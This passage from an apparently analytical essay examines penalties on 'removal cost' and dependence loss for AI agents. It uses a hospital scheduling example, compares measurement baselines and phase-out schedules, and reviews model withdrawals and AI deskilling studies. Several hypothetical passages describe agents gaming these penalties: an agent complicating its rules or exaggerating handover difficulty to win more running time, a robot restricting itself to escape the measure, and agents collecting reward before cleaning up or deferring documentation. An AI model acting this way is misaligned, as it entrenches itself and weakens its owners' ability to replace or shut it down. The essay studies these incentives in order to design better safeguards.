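| Stops keeping a paper copy | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cancels the refresher course | 20 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Retrains some of the staff | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Total | | | 40 | 30 | 20 |

Before the retraining, the total is 30 under every rule. Retraining raises it to 40 under an absolute rule, so the agent does better by leaving the staff as they are. A one-sided rule doesn't count the retraining, so the agent will skip it if it takes any time away from rewarded work. Only a signed rule gives the agent a reason to repair the damage, because retraining then lowers the total.

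The initial inaction baseline does not have this problem here. If doing nothing from the start would have left the dependence loss at zero, the penalty at the end is 20 under all three rules, and retraining reduces that penalty. The stepwise baseline gives no credit for moving back towards an earlier state, which prevents an agent from undoing good work but also fails to encourage repairs.

A signed rule would still let the benefit of agent D's redesigned wards cancel out the damage from its private format. Designers could limit an agent's credits to the total penalties it has already received, but D could still use the wards to cancel its full penalty of 30 unless each source of value were scored separately.

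### When the penalty cancels itself out

A signed rule that compares each state with the one before it can have no effect at all. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied *reward shaping*, in which designers add extra rewards to guide an agent as it learns. They give each state a score Φ, called its potential, and at each step add the discounted change in that score:

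$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

They proved that this never changes which behaviour is best. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a short derivation. When we add up the extra rewards over *T* steps, discounting each one, every intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. All that remains is

$$\gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The agent cannot change its starting state. In a task that never ends, the first term shrinks to zero if the scores are bounded.

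Suppose a designer uses dependence loss as the score, setting Φ to −*β* times the loss, so that the agent is penalized when dependence rises and rewarded when it falls. Take *β* = 1, weekly steps and *γ* = 0.9, and suppose the loss jumps from 0 to 30 in the first week and stays there. The penalty in the first week is 0.9 × 30 = 27. In every later week it is 27 − 30 = −3, which is a reward of 3. The discounted value of those rewards is 3 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 27, which exactly cancels the first week's penalty, so the agent has no reason to avoid the dependence.

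A comparison with a no-op doesn't cancel in this way. If doing nothing would leave the dependence loss *D* unchanged, the signed stepwise penalty is $D(s') - D(s)$, without the discount, and we can split it into two parts:

$$D(s') - D(s) = \big(\gamma D(s') - D(s)\big) + (1-\gamma)\,D(s').$$

The first part is potential-based shaping and doesn't change which behaviour is best. The second is a penalty at every step in proportion to the current dependence loss, here 3 a week for as long as the loss stays at 30. The signed stepwise penalty therefore keeps adding up while the dependence lasts. Comparing with doing nothing also leaves out any change in the loss that would have happened anyway. The shaping formula can't do this because it uses only successive states. Penalties under one-sided and absolute rules don't cancel either, because those rules never subtract anything when the loss falls.

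The cancellation is also incomplete in tasks that end. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the potential must be zero in every final state to guarantee that shaping has no effect. A designer who wants a penalty can break this condition on purpose. In *All's Well That Ends Well*, Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022) propose a side-effect penalty whose total depends only on the agent's final impact.

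For removal cost, this would penalise the dependence left at the end of the task but ignore any that developed and disappeared before then. That is a serious gap, because an owner may want to switch the agent off halfway through. Discounting also makes the final penalty small. Naiff and Goel give its size as $\gamma^T$ times the final deviation, so with a weekly $\gamma$ of 0.99, a dependence loss of 30 after three years counts as only about 6.

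### Harm already in motion

The stepwise baseline treats the consequences of the agent's earlier actions as normal. In Vika's example, an agent that goes to the store has no reason to close the front door behind it, because the door would stay open if the agent did nothing.

In another of Vika's examples, an agent has to drive along a straight road towards a red light where a pedestrian is crossing. Once it has accelerated, the car keeps moving at a constant speed, so doing nothing means running the light and hitting the pedestrian. Under an inaction rollout, the agent is therefore penalised for accelerating, whether or not it later stops. At the light, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome and brings no further penalty, while braking probably does. The initial inaction baseline does give the agent a reason to stop, because the outcome is compared with one where the car never set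 off.

Agents that take over a job temporarily create the same problem. Suppose a hospital's schedulers are ill and the agent takes over for a month, intending to hand the work back with full notes. The rollout assumes the agent does nothing after taking over, so it predicts that the hospital will be left without notes, and the full penalty applies on the first day. This may discourage the agent from helping. If it helps anyway, a one-sided rule gives it no reason to write the notes, and an absolute rule penalises it for writing them.

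Another commenter asks whether a baseline should reflect what ought to happen. Vika replies that its role is to filter out effects the agent did not cause. Specifying what ought to happen usually takes human input for each environment. As a compromise, Turner suggests training a simpler policy that behaves normally and using it in place of the no-op. A normal driver brakes at a red light, so running the light would count as a departure from the baseline. For the hospital, the default could be to hand over the notes at the end of every shift. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as normal, and a default policy trained on agents that never hand anything over would not help.

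### Losses too small to see

People often lose skills gradually, and the stepwise baseline is bad at detecting gradual loss. Suppose agent A's dependence loss of 30 builds up evenly over three years, or about 0.19 a week, as the staff forget how to schedule. If each weekly estimate of the change has a typical error of 5, the loss will be too small to detect in any single week.

Adding up the weeks doesn't help much. If the errors are independent, the total over 156 weeks has a typical error of about 62, twice the loss we want to measure. One-sided rules do worse because they count errors that look like losses and ignore those that look like gains, so the total would be about 310 even for an agent that caused no dependence. A single comparison across all three years, with the same error of 5, would show the loss clearly.

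Better measurement would not fully solve this, because the effect of a single step can be exactly zero. If the agent pauses for a second, nobody starts drawing up the rotas by hand, so the staff are no better at scheduling than if it had kept working. The same is true of a one-second pause at any other time. But if the agent had been idle for a year, the staff would have had to draw up the rotas themselves and would still know how. The effects of the single steps don't add up to the effect of the whole year, because people respond to an absence only when it is long enough to notice. The designer can lengthen the step to a week or a month, but a step that is right for one skill may be too short for another.

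### Tying its own hands

In the comments on Vika's post, Stuart Armstrong argues that the stepwise penalty is *time-inconsistent*, meaning that an agent would accept a loss now to restrict its own later choices. For example, a robot might be rewarded for reaching a blue button and penalized for changes in how easily it could reach a red one. Its route passes near the red button, so at each step it is penalized whether its ability to reach that button rises or falls.

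Suppose the robot can first block itself from moving south, towards the red button, for long enough to complete the trip. It receives a single penalty for doing this. After that, the red button is equally far out of reach whether the robot walks or stands still, so the rest of the trip brings no penalty. The robot never intended to go south, so it has given up only something it would have done in the imagined comparison.

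The same trick works against the starting-state and initial inaction baselines. In both, the comparison robot stays where it began, far from the red button. The real robot can walk up to the button and still match the baseline if it has made itself slow to press it.

A penalty that depends only on the current state and action is an ordinary reward, which normally makes an agent consistent. The robot is inconsistent here because the model leaves out its ability to restrict itself. Adding that ability to the model makes the robot consistent, but the penalty still depends on whether the robot has restricted itself, which we didn't want to measure.

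A penalty on dependence loss concerns people's prospects, so an agent couldn't reduce it merely by restricting itself, but it could still stop its later actions from affecting the measure. Suppose a hospital's agent changes the rota template every month, which adds 3 to the dependence loss, and then teaches the staff the new one, which removes 3. Over three years, the penalties total 216 under an absolute rule and 108 under a one-sided rule. If the agent instead wiped out manual scheduling, it would incur a penalty of 30 and no more after that, because the templates would no longer affect $V_{\text{off}}$. Under a signed rule the monthly changes cancel, so the agent would have no reason to do this.

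### Two repairs

Both main proposals for fixing these problems start the baseline before the latest action but after deployment.

Vika suggests restarting the initial inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a task reward, so that later actions are compared with a world where the agent did nothing after that reward. Once an agent has been rewarded for rescuing the vase, the new baseline includes the intact vase, and the agent has no reason to put it back. A driver who earns a reward only on arrival still has a reason to stop at the red light, because the baseline still starts at the beginning of the journey. Rollouts are still necessary at each restart and at the end, to catch delayed harm from the agent's earlier actions.

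The repair assumes that rewards are rare and come only when a task is complete. If the hospital's agent takes its three damaging actions and retrains the staff before earning a reward, the penalty at the restart is 20, so the retraining has reduced the penalty. If it earns a reward after each action, every restart adds the damage so far to the baseline, and the retraining again brings a penalty under an absolute rule and nothing under a one-sided one. An agent that produces a rota every week would have a new baseline every week. It would also gain by collecting its reward before cleaning up, since it would then have no reason to clean up.

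The other repair starts the baseline a fixed length of time before the present. Naiff and Goel see such a window as a possible middle ground, because it gives an agent a reason to undo recent changes, such as the open door, but not old ones. A window also helps measure slow skill loss. Over a year, agent A's dependence loss grows by 10, which is easier to detect than 0.19, and a year without the agent's work is long enough that the staff in the baseline would have kept in practice.

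Suppose the window is a year, and each week the agent receives a penalty equal to 1/52 of the difference between the actual dependence loss and what the loss would have been had the agent done nothing for the past year. An action that adds 10 to the loss brings a total penalty of 10 if the agent never repairs the damage. After a year the action drops out of the window, and the damage becomes part of the baseline. If the agent repairs the damage after 13 weeks, a one-sided rule penalizes it by only 2.5 in total.

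An absolute rule would penalize the agent by 5. The damaging action leaves the window 13 weeks before the repair does, and during those weeks the baseline hospital has the damage but not the repair, so the repair counts as a deviation. Under that rule, repairing the damage lowers the agent's total penalty only if the repair happens in the first half of the window. Under a one-sided rule, a repair lowers the penalty at any time until the window closes, but by less the later it happens, so an agent that finds repairs burdensome may prefer to wait.

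A longer window gives the agent more time in which repairs improve its score, but it also makes the comparison harder to estimate. A one-year window requires estimating how the hospital would have managed if its agent had been idle for the past year. That is easier than estimating three years without the agent, but the estimate still has to account for how the staff would have reacted.

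## Comparing with a gradual phase-out

When there is no emergency, owners who want to remove an agent can give people time to adjust. $V_{\text{phase}}$ then replaces $V_{\text{off}}$ in the removal cost, whichever reference world we use. Researchers who study impact measures have written little about gradual removal, and the most detailed practical guidance comes from financial regulation.

### Writing the schedule down

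$V_{\text{phase}}$ has no definite value until somebody specifies the phase-out schedule. Suppose the hospital phases the agent out over a year. For the first three months, the staff draw up practice rotas and compare them with the agent's. They take over the rotas for the outpatient clinics in month 4, the wards in month 7 and the operating theatres in month 10, and the managers switch the agent off at the end of month 12.

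A different handover order would give a different value. Leaving the theatres until last gives the staff the most practice before the hardest job, but if the agent had to be removed in month 8, nobody would yet have scheduled an operation by hand. Handing over the theatres early reduces that risk but would probably cause more mistakes at the start.

What people do during a phase-out can matter as much as how long it lasts. If everybody at the hospital carries on as before until the last day, the phase-out only postpones a sudden switch-off.

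The schedule also has to state whether the agent writes notes and answers questions or just carries on with its remaining duties. Managers removing an agent because it misbehaved can't count on its notes, so they should forecast $V_{\text{phase}}$ both with and without its help.

### Service received and disruption avoided

In the hospital example, $V_{\text{phase}} - V_{\text{off}}$ is 45 for agent A and 15 for agent B. This difference is what the hospital gains by phasing the agent out instead of switching it off immediately, ignoring any harm the agent might do in the meantime. Part of the gain comes from the agent's continued work, and the rest comes from disruption the hospital avoids by preparing.

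To separate them, we need to know what a year is worth once people have fully adjusted to working without the agent. Call this the settled level. It is 100 with A and 105 with B, whose plain records and trained staff remain. Let *W* be the amount by which the wind-down period beats the settled level, and let $D_{\text{off}}$ and $D_{\text{phase}}$ be the total shortfalls below it after a switch-off and after the end of a phase-out. Then

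$$V_{\text{phase}} - V_{\text{off}} = W + (D_{\text{off}} - D_{\text{phase}}).$$

The table applies this to a one-year phase-out of each agent, and to a year's delay in which nobody prepares for A's removal.

| | A, phased out | B, phased out | A, switched off a year late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 115 | 120 | 130 |
| Year 2 | 100 | 105 | 80 |
| Year 3 | 100 | 105 | 90 |
| Total | 315 | 330 | 300 |
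| Gain over switching off now | 45 | 15 | 30 |
| of which service, *W* | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| of which disruption avoided | 30 | 0 | 0 |

Both phase-outs provide the same service. A's larger gain comes entirely from avoiding the 30 that the hospital would lose while its staff relearned the work. A large gap between $V_{\text{phase}}$ and $V_{\text{off}}$ therefore shouldn't count in an agent's favour, since here it mostly reflects how bad a sudden switch-off would be.

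Delaying A's removal gains 30 over switching it off now, but all of that comes from another year of the agent's work. The staff are just as unprepared when the year ends, although the total alone makes the delay look like a moderately successful phase-out. With B, a delay would be better than a gradual handover because the staff already know how to do the work and gain nothing from taking it over in stages. The hospital would get 130 in the first year and 105 in each of the next two, or 340 in all.

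### What the agent can hand over

When we compared an agent that continues with one that its owners switch off now, the loss was *S* + *H*, the service that stops plus the damage from dependence. A phase-out gives the agent time to pass some of its service on. If *T* is the value that staff or other software can keep providing after the agent has gone, the loss becomes

$$V_{\text{on}} - V_{\text{phase}} = (S - T) - W + D_{\text{phase}}.$$

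Suppose agent A has learned which surgeons tend to overrun and which wards can lend a nurse. If A writes this down during the wind-down, and the notes are worth 5 a year to the hospital after A is gone, $V_{\text{phase}}$ rises from 315 to 325 and the loss falls from 75 to 65. But A can't teach the staff to redraw the whole rota in seconds when somebody calls in sick, as it does, so the hospital still loses that part of A's service unless it buys another agent.

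A penalty on this loss rewards an agent for documenting its work, training people and keeping records that other software can read. But it still penalises service that nobody else can provide, so the useless agent C ranks best. Comparing the phase-out with $V_{\text{never}}$ would avoid this, but A's service during the wind-down would again hide its dependence loss.

### How the cost changes with length

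A loss figure based on a single schedule may depend more on the schedule than on the agent. Managers can learn more by forecasting the loss for wind-downs of several lengths and plotting the results. The following figures assume that the wind-down provides service at a rate of 15 a year, as in the one-year example, and that A's staff can relearn most of the work in half a year.

| Length of phase-out | Loss from removing A | of which disruption | Loss from removing B | of which disruption |
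|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 30 | 75 | 0 |
| 6 months | 92.5 | 10 | 67.5 | 0 |
| 1 year | 75 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| 2 years | 60 | 0 | 45 | 0 |

The total loss keeps falling as the schedule gets longer because the agent works for longer, so anyone who chose the length with the lowest total would keep putting off the end date. The disruption is more informative. For A, it reaches zero at one year, so a second year wouldn't help the staff adjust any further. For B, it is zero from the start, which shows that B has created no dependence.

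Managers can also use the plot to weigh a longer schedule against the risk of leaving the agent on. Extending A's phase-out from six months to a year gains 17.5. If a failure would mean a loss of 300 for the hospital, the extension is worth it only when the chance of failure in the extra six months is below about 6%. Extending the phase-out from one year to two gains 15, so the chance of failure in the extra year would have to be below 5%.

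### Who decides how long it takes

Suppose the hospital's policy is to allow as much time as the handover needs. Agent A could then make its scheduling rules so complicated that the staff would take two years to learn them. The managers would extend the schedule from one year to two, and the measured loss would fall from 75 to 60. A would have lowered its penalty and gained a year of running time by becoming harder to replace. It might also get the extension without changing the rules, by training the staff slowly if that is its job, or by exaggerating the difficulty if managers ask for its advice.

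A schedule fixed at one year reverses the incentive. The staff would be only partly trained when the agent left, and if that caused disruption worth 15, the loss would rise from 75 to 90. The schedule's length therefore has to be independent of the agent. Managers can set it before deployment, without relying on the agent's own estimate, and use the same length for every agent that does the same job. The schedule is only a standard for measurement, so managers can still take longer over a real removal.

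People can extend a phase-out schedule without any help from an AI system. In February 2026, during a dispute over which military uses of its Claude models the AI company Anthropic would allow, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the models. Fortune (2026) reported that agencies such as the Pentagon would get six months to phase them out. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the Pentagon's deadline was originally 27 August. A memo of 6 March moved it to 2 September, and an almost identical memo of 2 April restarted the 180-day period and moved the deadline to 29 September.

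Retraining people was probably a bigger obstacle than replacing the software. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, while retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. In March, an official told Bloomberg Government that it would take more than a month even to start moving away from the Anthropic products that US forces were using in operations in Iran (*Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). The schedule also relied on Anthropic's help. Defense One (2026) reported that Trump threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it was unhelpful during the phase-out.

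The March memo allowed exemptions for critical national security work only "where no viable alternative exists", CBS News reported. This lets the tools that are hardest to replace stay longest. That may be sensible for an army, but a removal-cost penalty is supposed to stop agents from benefiting from being hard to replace.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2854* (2023), known as the Data Act, addresses a similar conflict of interest in cloud computing by setting a time limit. It gives customers the right to move to another provider, but their current provider may want the move to be slow. Under the rules reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VI*, the current provider has at most 30 days after a notice period to complete the switch, during which it must help the customer and keep the service running. If the provider considers this technically unfeasible, it must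 notify the customer within 14 working days, justify the claim and propose another period, which, in Hannes Snellman's copy, cannot exceed seven months. Managers could treat an agent's requests for more time the same way, with a short default period, a duty to give reasons and an upper limit.

### When there is no time for a handover

The loss from phasing out an agent can be small even when switching it off suddenly would be disastrous. Suppose agent F keeps everything in a private format but would competently hand it all over if the managers gave it a year's notice. $V_{\text{phase}}$ is 330, the same as for B, so the loss from phasing out either agent is 60. But if F stopped tonight, the hospital would be left with nothing it could read, and $V_{\text{off}}$ might be 150. The loss from switching F off would then be 240, compared with 75 for B.

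Under the phase-out comparison, an agent gets as much credit for being ready to document its work as for having documented it. Training on this comparison alone could therefore teach agents to put off documentation until somebody gives notice. The documentation would then be missing if the owners had to stop the agent at once, and an untrustworthy agent might not write it even with notice. So managers also need to know the loss from an immediate switch-off, whatever weight they give it.

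The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers both cases for banks, insurers and other financial firms that buy computing services from outside suppliers. When a service supports a critical or important function, the firm must be able to leave the contract without disrupting its business or harming the service its clients receive. It needs a documented exit plan that it tests and reviews, and a transition plan for moving the service and its data to another supplier or in-house. It also needs contingency measures to keep the business running if the supplier fails.

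Several of DORA's rules apply before anything has gone wrong. Before signing a contract, a firm must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace. The contract must provide for the return of data in an easily accessible format and a transition period during which the supplier keeps working. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024) adds detail to these rules, requiring an exit plan for each contract that allows for unexpected termination and has a realistic schedule.

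DORA's articles on exit don't mention AI, but a bank that bought an AI agent to run a critical function would probably have to follow them. They would be a good model for a hospital too, with two reservations. The transition period has to suit the complexity of the service, and a supplier or an agent could make the service more complex. The rules also require firms to have an exit plan and test it, but not to estimate how much worse off anyone would be after the exit.

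### Withdrawals of AI models

AI companies regularly withdraw models that people still use, sometimes without notice. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, pointed out that there was "no deprecation period at all". Users protested, and within about a day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4o would return for subscribers. A few days later it was available by default to all paying users, and VentureBeat reported that Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

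On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Fifteen days is short notice, but OpenAI had already given users almost six months to move to the model's successors by bringing it back. OpenAI said it had done so because some subscribers needed more time to transition important uses, such as generating creative ideas, and liked the model's conversational style. By the announcement, only 0.1% of users were choosing GPT-4o each day.

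That figure suggests that most people could switch, but it doesn't show how much the remaining users lost or whether those who had left were as well off with the new models. It may also include free users, who couldn't choose GPT-4o because OpenAI had restored it only for paying users.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from the days around the first removal of GPT-4o. About 13% described practical dependence, such as work processes built around the model, and about 27% expressed emotional attachment. A phase-out can help with work processes because people have time to rebuild them, but it may do little for attachment. One user, who had a companion named Rui, wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui", so for that user no other model could take over the role. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all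 of them people who chose to speak out, so the percentages don't show how common either kind of loss was among users in general.

For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Posting peaked around the February retirement, which came with notice, rather than the August removal, which came without notice. But the February removal was also meant to be permanent, and the protesters had had six months to organise, so the peak doesn't show that notice made the loss worse. Among posts that made a demand, about 42% asked OpenAI to keep or restore access, while about 12% asked for a fairer transition, such as more notice, time to migrate or an adequate replacement. These figures suggest that many of these users wanted the model to stay and would not have been satisfied by a better schedule. A language model sorted the posts into categories,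 and Wu has so far published only interim checks of its reliability.

*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), another study of the first removal, covers its first 48 hours. It recommends gradual rollouts, clearly announced schedules and short periods when the old and new models are both available. These suggestions are reasonable, but a study of one abrupt change can't show how much they would help. OpenAI has since adopted something similar for organisations. Customers whose work relies on certain older models can keep them for a limited transition period, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

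A US export control directive forced a much more sudden withdrawal on 12 June 2026. It barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's two most advanced models. To comply, Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would start restoring access the next day (Xinhua, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*, 2026).

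This was close to a pure switch-off, but we can learn little from it about dependence. Anthropic had launched the models on 9 June, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive*, so customers had had three days to come to rely on them. They could also still use Claude Opus 4.8, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig noted. A writer at ServeTheHome, a computer hardware site, said a software project stalled because the older models were much less accurate at it. That is a loss of service, but one person's experience isn't enough to estimate how large the loss was for everyone else. The reports on these withdrawals describe protests, delays and stalled work, but to measure the loss, researchers have had to compare what people achieve with and without AI.

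## Estimating the loss from studies in which AI was taken away

A researcher who measures the same people before they start using an AI tool, while they use it and after they lose it can estimate three of the four quantities. The first measurement estimates $V_{\text{never}}$, as long as nothing else would have changed. The second gives $V_{\text{on}}$ and the third $V_{\text{off}}$. Researchers who have taken such measurements were not trying to estimate the loss from removal, so their results need some care when used this way. They counted polyps found, problems solved or code written, which are only parts of human welfare. The tools they studied helped people do a job, whereas the hospital's scheduling agent does the job for them.

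### Before and after AI in Polish colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes any adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. A higher rate is associated with better protection against cancer.

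Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool at the end of 2021 and then used it on randomly chosen days. In the three months before the tool arrived, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, they found them in 25.3% of examinations on days with the tool and 22.4% on days without it.

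If we treat these rates as estimates of welfare, switching the tool off costs 2.9 points against continuing and 6.0 points against never having deployed it. The two differ because doctors found fewer adenomas with the tool than they had before it came:

$$25.3 - 22.4 = (25.3 - 28.4) + (28.4 - 22.4).$$

Like the human in Carey and Everitt's example, the patients would have been better off if the tool had never been introduced, but removing it now would leave them worse off than keeping it. A manager who compared only the days with and without the tool would see a modest reason to keep it, and would miss that detection was higher before it was introduced.

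The 2.9-point loss comes from comparing days within the same three months, so outside events should affect both sides equally. But the difference is small for this number of patients. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 7.5, so the true figure could be zero. The 6.0-point loss is statistically clearer, with an interval from 1.6 to 10.5, but it comes from comparing two different periods, and other things changed between them.

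One of those things was the number of patients. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more people off their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers detection, and more of them were men, which raises it. After adjusting for age, sex and symptoms, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma without the tool were 31% lower in the second period than in the first (odds ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.89).

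Adjustment can only account for factors that were recorded, though. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study has no figures for how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can affect detection considerably. She also finds it unclear whether all the later patients examined without the tool were randomly assigned to that group, which would weaken the 2.9 figure as well. Chance may also have contributed. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, 12.1 points, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that an unusually good first period could explain some of that fall. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, concludes that evidence of this kind does not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

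The effect on patients may also be smaller than 6 points suggests. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was almost the same in both periods (0.062 and 0.063 per examination).

Even if the fall in detection is real, it reflects only the first day or so without the tool. The doctors could expect it back soon, and they may have paid less attention than if it had been removed permanently.

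Randomised trials usually measure the benefit of AI by comparing assisted examinations with unassisted ones, and a meta-analysis of 20 such trials put the gain at 8.1 points. Budzyń and colleagues point out that if the doctors in the unassisted group had been using AI in their other work, their results estimate $V_{\text{off}}$ rather than $V_{\text{never}}$, and some of the apparent benefit reflects their dependence on AI. Zhou replies, fairly, that nobody can tell how often this happened without checking who was in each trial's comparison group.

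### A longer trial in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 examinations in each phase. The third phase came after the tool had been removed, so it is closer to $V_{\text{off}}$ than the Polish days without AI are. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory to confirm the type of polyp.

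The seven inexperienced doctors, who had each done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, went from 31.9% to 39.5% with the tool and then to 36.3% without it. The six experienced doctors hardly changed.

| Detection rate, % | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again | Switch-off against continuation | Switch-off against never deployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4 | 25.3 | 22.4 | 2.9 | 6.0 |
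| Norway, inexperienced doctors | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 | 3.2 | −4.4 |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 | −0.5 | 1.1 |

The first two rows show why one comparison isn't enough. The losses are almost identical when compared with continued use of the tool, but compared with a world without it, the Polish doctors appear to have lost skill and the inexperienced Norwegians to have gained it.

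Most of that gain, however, comes from a change in which doctors did the examinations. Three of the inexperienced doctors, all of whom had started with below-average rates, did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the third phase. If we correct for this by giving each doctor the same weight in every phase as in the third, the rates become 35.8%, 43.1% and 36.3%. The loss against continuation then roughly doubles to 6.8 points, and the dependence loss is −0.5 points, close to zero.

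Pedersen and colleagues' own adjusted figures show the same pattern. Compared with the first phase, the odds ratio for the inexperienced doctors was 1.43 with the tool (interval 1.11 to 1.84), so the tool helped while they had it. After its removal, the odds ratio was 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34), which shows no clear lasting effect.

The finding of "no significant deskilling" doesn't rule out a small loss. For the inexperienced doctors, that last interval corresponds to unassisted detection of between about 27% and 39%, from a starting rate of 31.9%. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio after removal was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. Both intervals exclude the Polish estimate of 0.69, so the trial is good evidence against a lasting loss of that size, although the two studies counted different things.

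The trial could also have missed a loss because trainees normally improve. The inexperienced doctors' first and third phases were on average 17 months apart. If they would have improved at finding polyps in that time without AI, $V_{\text{never}}$ is higher than their first-phase rate, and a return to that rate hides a loss. Using the first-phase rate as the baseline would therefore repeat the mistake of freezing the starting state. Pedersen and colleagues found no significant rise in detection over time, which makes the problem less worrying, but their third-phase patients were also older and less likely to have inflammatory bowel disease, and both differences make polyps easier to find.

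The two studies may both be right. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors do worse without AI while they are still using it in other examinations, and recover once it is removed altogether. If so, the dependence loss is real but short, like agent A's, and its size depends mainly on how soon after the switch-off researchers measure it. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied on the tool, and so had little to lose when it was removed. It did not improve their detection rate, and some of them found its sound signal disturbing.

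### Comparing with people who never had the tool

A control group that never gets the AI accounts for changes that would have happened over time anyway, because its members also age, practise and improve. The difference between the two groups after the AI is removed directly estimates the dependence loss. Most such experiments study learning, so the loss they detect is usually a skill that people never acquired, rather than one they had and forgot, as the hospital's schedulers did.

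In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested AI help with maths practice on nearly a thousand secondary school students. Some had a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, some had an AI tutor designed to protect learning, and others had neither. The tutor offered hints designed by teachers instead of solutions, according to *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026). During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised grades by 48% and the tutor by 127%. Once access ended, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% worse than those who had never had a chatbot. The tutor's safeguards largely prevented this loss.

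Suppose for simplicity that the practice and the later test were equally hard, and set the control group's grade at 100 in both.

| | Ordinary chatbot | Guarded tutor |
|---|---|---|
| With AI, $V_{\text{on}}$ | 148 | 227 |
| After AI, $V_{\text{off}}$ | 83 | about 100 |
| Never had AI, $V_{\text{never}}$ | 100 | 100 |
| Switch-off against continuation | 65 | about 127 |
| Switch-off against never deployed | 17 | about 0 |

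The guarded tutor is better in every respect a teacher would care about, but removing it causes nearly twice the loss when measured against the continuation baseline. A training penalty on that loss would therefore penalize the better tutor more.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Participants in the AI groups could ask GPT-5, which already had the answers, for help with a series of problems. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and set three more problems. The table shows the average share of those last problems that each group solved.

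| Experiment | Had AI, then lost it | Never had AI | Dependence loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 17 points |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 6 points |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 13 points |

The first result is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, which removed 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group, whose weaker members could get the answers from GPT-5. In the second experiment, everyone took an unaided test at the start, which corrected this problem. The researchers also gave the control group a sidebar of worked solutions, then removed it, so both groups faced a sudden change on the screen. The second experiment's loss of 6 points is therefore the more reliable figure for fractions.

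People who had lost the AI were also more likely to skip problems, though in the improved fractions experiment the difference could have been due to chance. Part of the loss may therefore be in patience rather than skill. Participants' pay didn't depend on their answers, whereas hospital staff would have much stronger reasons to keep trying. The participants had used the AI for only a few minutes, and the researchers tested them immediately afterwards, so the experiments can't show whether the loss would fade by the next day or build up over years of use.

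Contractor and Reyes found a change in the opposite direction. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half of the sessions allowed AI. Everyone took a test immediately afterwards without help, and students from the AI sessions scored 7.2 points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were 3.9 points ahead, although this difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.068). If it is real, the dependence loss is −3.9, and the students resemble a hospital that has had agent B and lost it.

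The essays can also be used for a comparison with $V_{\text{on}}$. Graders rated essays from the AI sessions 0.34 standard deviations better than the others when AI was available, and 0.24 better a week later when it was not. If the two essays are comparable, these students lost only about 0.10 standard deviations relative to continuation, because they kept most of the improvement.

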